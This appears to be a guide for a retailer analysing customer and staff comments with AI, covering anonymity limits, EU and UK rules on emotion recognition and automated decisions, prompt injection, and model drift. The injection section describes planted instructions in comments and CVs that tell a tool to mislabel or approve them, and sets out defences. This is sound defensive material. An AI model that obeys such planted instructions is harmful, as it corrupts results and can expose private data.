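The retailer can set a minimum group size, perhaps ten, and apply it to any group whose results a reader could work out by subtraction. It can also limit summaries to themes that at least five people raised, using counts from the labels, and leave out quotations, job titles and health details. Managers should receive the finished summary rather than a chat tool connected to the answers, because they could get around the minimum by asking the tool what early-shift staff said about the rota.

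Before the summary goes out, someone who knows the team and is already allowed to read the answers should try to guess from it who said what. These limits will also hide a serious accusation that only one person makes, so staff need a separate, confidential way to report harassment or danger.

### Emotion recognition at work

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems used "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Read literally, the ban would cover a program that labels an employee's survey answer "angry".

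The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, interpret the ban more narrowly. Elsewhere, the Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that uses biometric data, meaning data drawn from a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or voice. The ban doesn't use that term, but the Commission argues that it should be similar in scope to the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. The rhythm of an employee's typing is biometric data, but the words they type are not.

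| Use of AI | Under the Commission's reading |
|---|---|
| Labelling the words of customer comments | Outside the ban |
| Labelling the words of staff survey answers | Outside the ban |
| Inferring staff emotions from typing rhythm | Banned |
| Inferring call-centre agents' anger from their voices | Banned |
| Inferring customers' anger from their voices | Not banned, but high-risk |

A sentiment tool is therefore permitted if it reads only the transcript of a call, but not if it analyses the agent's tone of voice. Detecting a raised voice counts as emotion recognition only if the tool concludes from it that the agent is angry. The Commission does allow emotion recognition for an agent's own training, provided that HR never sees the results and they don't affect the agent's job.

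Some cases are still uncertain. The Commission's example of permitted text analysis concerns the tone of an article, not messages from staff. However, the Future of Privacy Forum, in *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, also understands the guidelines to exclude written text from the ban. The Forum says it is unclear whether the ban covers a tool that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber. A call recording contains both voices, so a tool meant to track customers' emotions could also track the agent's. The retailer should switch off voice-emotion features for staff, not just ignore the results.

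The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that the guidelines aren't binding and that the Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change that date but set 2 December 2027 as the start of the main duties for high-risk uses such as emotion recognition. According to the National Law Review, the duty to tell people about emotion recognition was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026. A retailer that analyses the voices of customers in the EU for emotion must therefore already tell them.

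A use outside the ban can still break other rules. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, the Hungarian regulator found that Budapest Bank had breached the GDPR by using AI to infer the emotions of customers and employees from their voices, and ordered it to stop. A sentiment score for an employee's written answers is personal data too. The AI Act separately classes AI that evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, whether it uses voice or text. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes draft Commission guidance that advises suppliers of general-purpose tools to exclude such uses in their contracts. The retailer's supplier may have done so, so the retailer should check its contract before it scores staff.

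### Scores that feed a decision about a person

Data-protection law has extra rules for decisions that software makes without human involvement and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling* (2026) lists access to credit, employment, housing and public services as examples.

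The retailer's quarterly chart isn't used to decide anything about an individual, and moving a ticket up the queue would rarely have a significant effect. Automatically cutting a driver's shifts when more than 5% of the comments about them are scored as negative probably would have a significant effect. It would also be unfair, because two comments wrongly scored as negative would be enough to put a driver with 30 comments over the threshold.

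On 5 February 2026, the UK relaxed its rules on automated decision-making. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. The safeguards require the retailer to tell the driver about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that the rules remain stricter for decisions that use special category data, which includes health details. A comment about a driver's illness could therefore trigger the stricter rules unintentionally. The EU has kept the older rules, so a retailer with staff in both places must follow both sets.

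A decision may still fall under these rules if a manager only clicks "approve", because the test in UK law is whether a human was meaningfully involved. In the EU, the Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation receiving it relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a summary that a manager reads instead of the complaints. The manager should read the comments, have the authority to disagree with the score and record the reason for the decision.

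### Instructions planted in a comment

A customer reporting a broken lamp might add a sentence telling the software to label the comment positive, and the model may follow that instruction. This is called prompt injection. It works because the retailer's instruction and the customer's comment reach the model as one sequence of tokens. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the similar example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling a screening tool to approve it.

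Databases once had a comparable weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Developers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. David C argues that language models have no such separation, because they only predict the next token from all the text so far. He doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this and recommends designing systems so that a successful attack can do little harm.

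**Limited permissions** matter most. David C recommends that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger can't issue refunds or open other customers' orders, so a tool that reads strangers' comments shouldn't be able to either. It can suggest a refund for a person or a fixed rule to approve. With these limits, a planted instruction in the retailer's column can at worst produce a wrong label. The same instruction could expose private data if it reached an agent that can send email and search customer records.

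**Separating comments from instructions** makes an attack harder but not impossible. The prompt can put each comment between clear markers and tell the model to treat everything inside them as material to classify. The retailer should also send one comment per call, so that a planted instruction can change only that comment's label. In a batch of 770, it could affect the results for all the others.

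Fixed output formats limit what a successful attack can produce. Ordinary code, rather than another model, should accept only labels on the retailer's list and send everything else to a person. An attacker can still get text wrongly labelled "positive", because that label is allowed. Summaries can't be restricted to a list, so the retailer should display them as plain text and remove any links, which might lead staff to a fraudulent site.

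David C warns against relying on filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether. Phrase searches are still useful for finding comments to review. Someone should also look at rejected outputs, complaints labelled positive and sudden changes in one product's score. Attackers often need several attempts, so a run of rejected outputs may be an early warning.

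To investigate these cases, the retailer needs to log the model's inputs and outputs. Those logs contain personal data, so they need restricted access and a deletion date, like every other copy of that data. The retailer can also test its defences by planting a few harmless instructions in a copy of the column. If the tool follows one, staff can see which limits held. Ignoring them all is only weak evidence that the tool will resist instructions worded differently.

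### When the model changes and the customers don't

Suppliers replace models, sometimes with little notice, as users of Excel's withdrawn COPILOT function discovered. Suppose the retailer's old model finds 85% of negative comments and wrongly marks 7.5% of the others as negative, as in the earlier worked example. In February the supplier switches to a model that finds 80% of negative comments and wrongly marks 2% of the others. The supplier can fairly call this an improvement, because overall accuracy rises from 91% to 94.4% when 20% of comments are negative.

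| Month | Model | Truly negative | Reported negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Old | 20% | 23.0% |
| February | New | 20% | 17.6% |
| March | New | 26% | 22.3% |

February's figure is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.176. Service did not change in February, and it was much worse in March than in January. But a manager looking at the last column would think that it improved in February and returned to normal in March. The retailer had decided to act on a rise of three points, and the chart does not show a rise of six.

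To measure how much of the change comes from the model, the retailer can relabel January's comments with the new model. If the result is 17.6% instead of 23%, the whole difference comes from the model, because the comments are identical. The retailer can then relabel earlier months so that the chart uses one model throughout or, if relabelling would cost too much, clearly mark where the model changed.

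A regular routine makes such changes easier to notice.

1. **Record the version.** With every batch of labels, save the model's exact name and version, the full prompt, the settings, the category list, the date and the number of missing labels. If the supplier offers a choice, pick a dated version rather than one called "latest", which may change without warning.
2. **Rerun a fixed test set after every change.** This includes small edits to the prompt. Compare the old and new versions on the same hand-labelled comments before switching.
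3. **Label a fresh random sample every month.** People should label it without seeing the tool's answers, as before.

In the earlier test, people marked 80 of the 400 hand-labelled comments as negative. The old model marked 92, and the new one would mark about 70. The retailer should look at the individual changes as well as the totals. If 30 labels changed from negative to not negative and 8 changed the other way, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Running the old model twice on the same comments shows how many labels change even when the model stays the same. As before, the retailer shouldn't use these 400 comments to improve its prompt.

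A fixed test set can't detect a change in what customers write about. Suppose the retailer starts selling lamps by subscription, and customers complain that they "can't pause the plan". No comment in the old test set mentions subscriptions, so the tool could score 91% on it every month while missing most of the new complaints. The monthly sample can reveal these errors because it comes from current comments.

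The sample size depends on how small a change managers want to detect. If staff label 100 comments a month, prediction-powered inference gives a quarterly figure with a margin of about 3.5 points, assuming error rates like the old model's. The margin on the difference between two quarters is about five points. Reducing that to three points takes about 300 comments a month, which would take each reader an hour and 40 minutes. A retailer that can't spare the time can still use 100 comments a month to catch large failures, but it shouldn't treat a three-point rise as established.

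The retailer can spot some warning signs without hand labels. If the "other" category grows from 4% of comments to 9%, customers have probably started writing about something the list doesn't cover. The retailer should also record changes to the survey. If the comment box moves from the checkout page to an email sent after delivery, more customers will mention late parcels, even if the courier is no slower and the model is the same.
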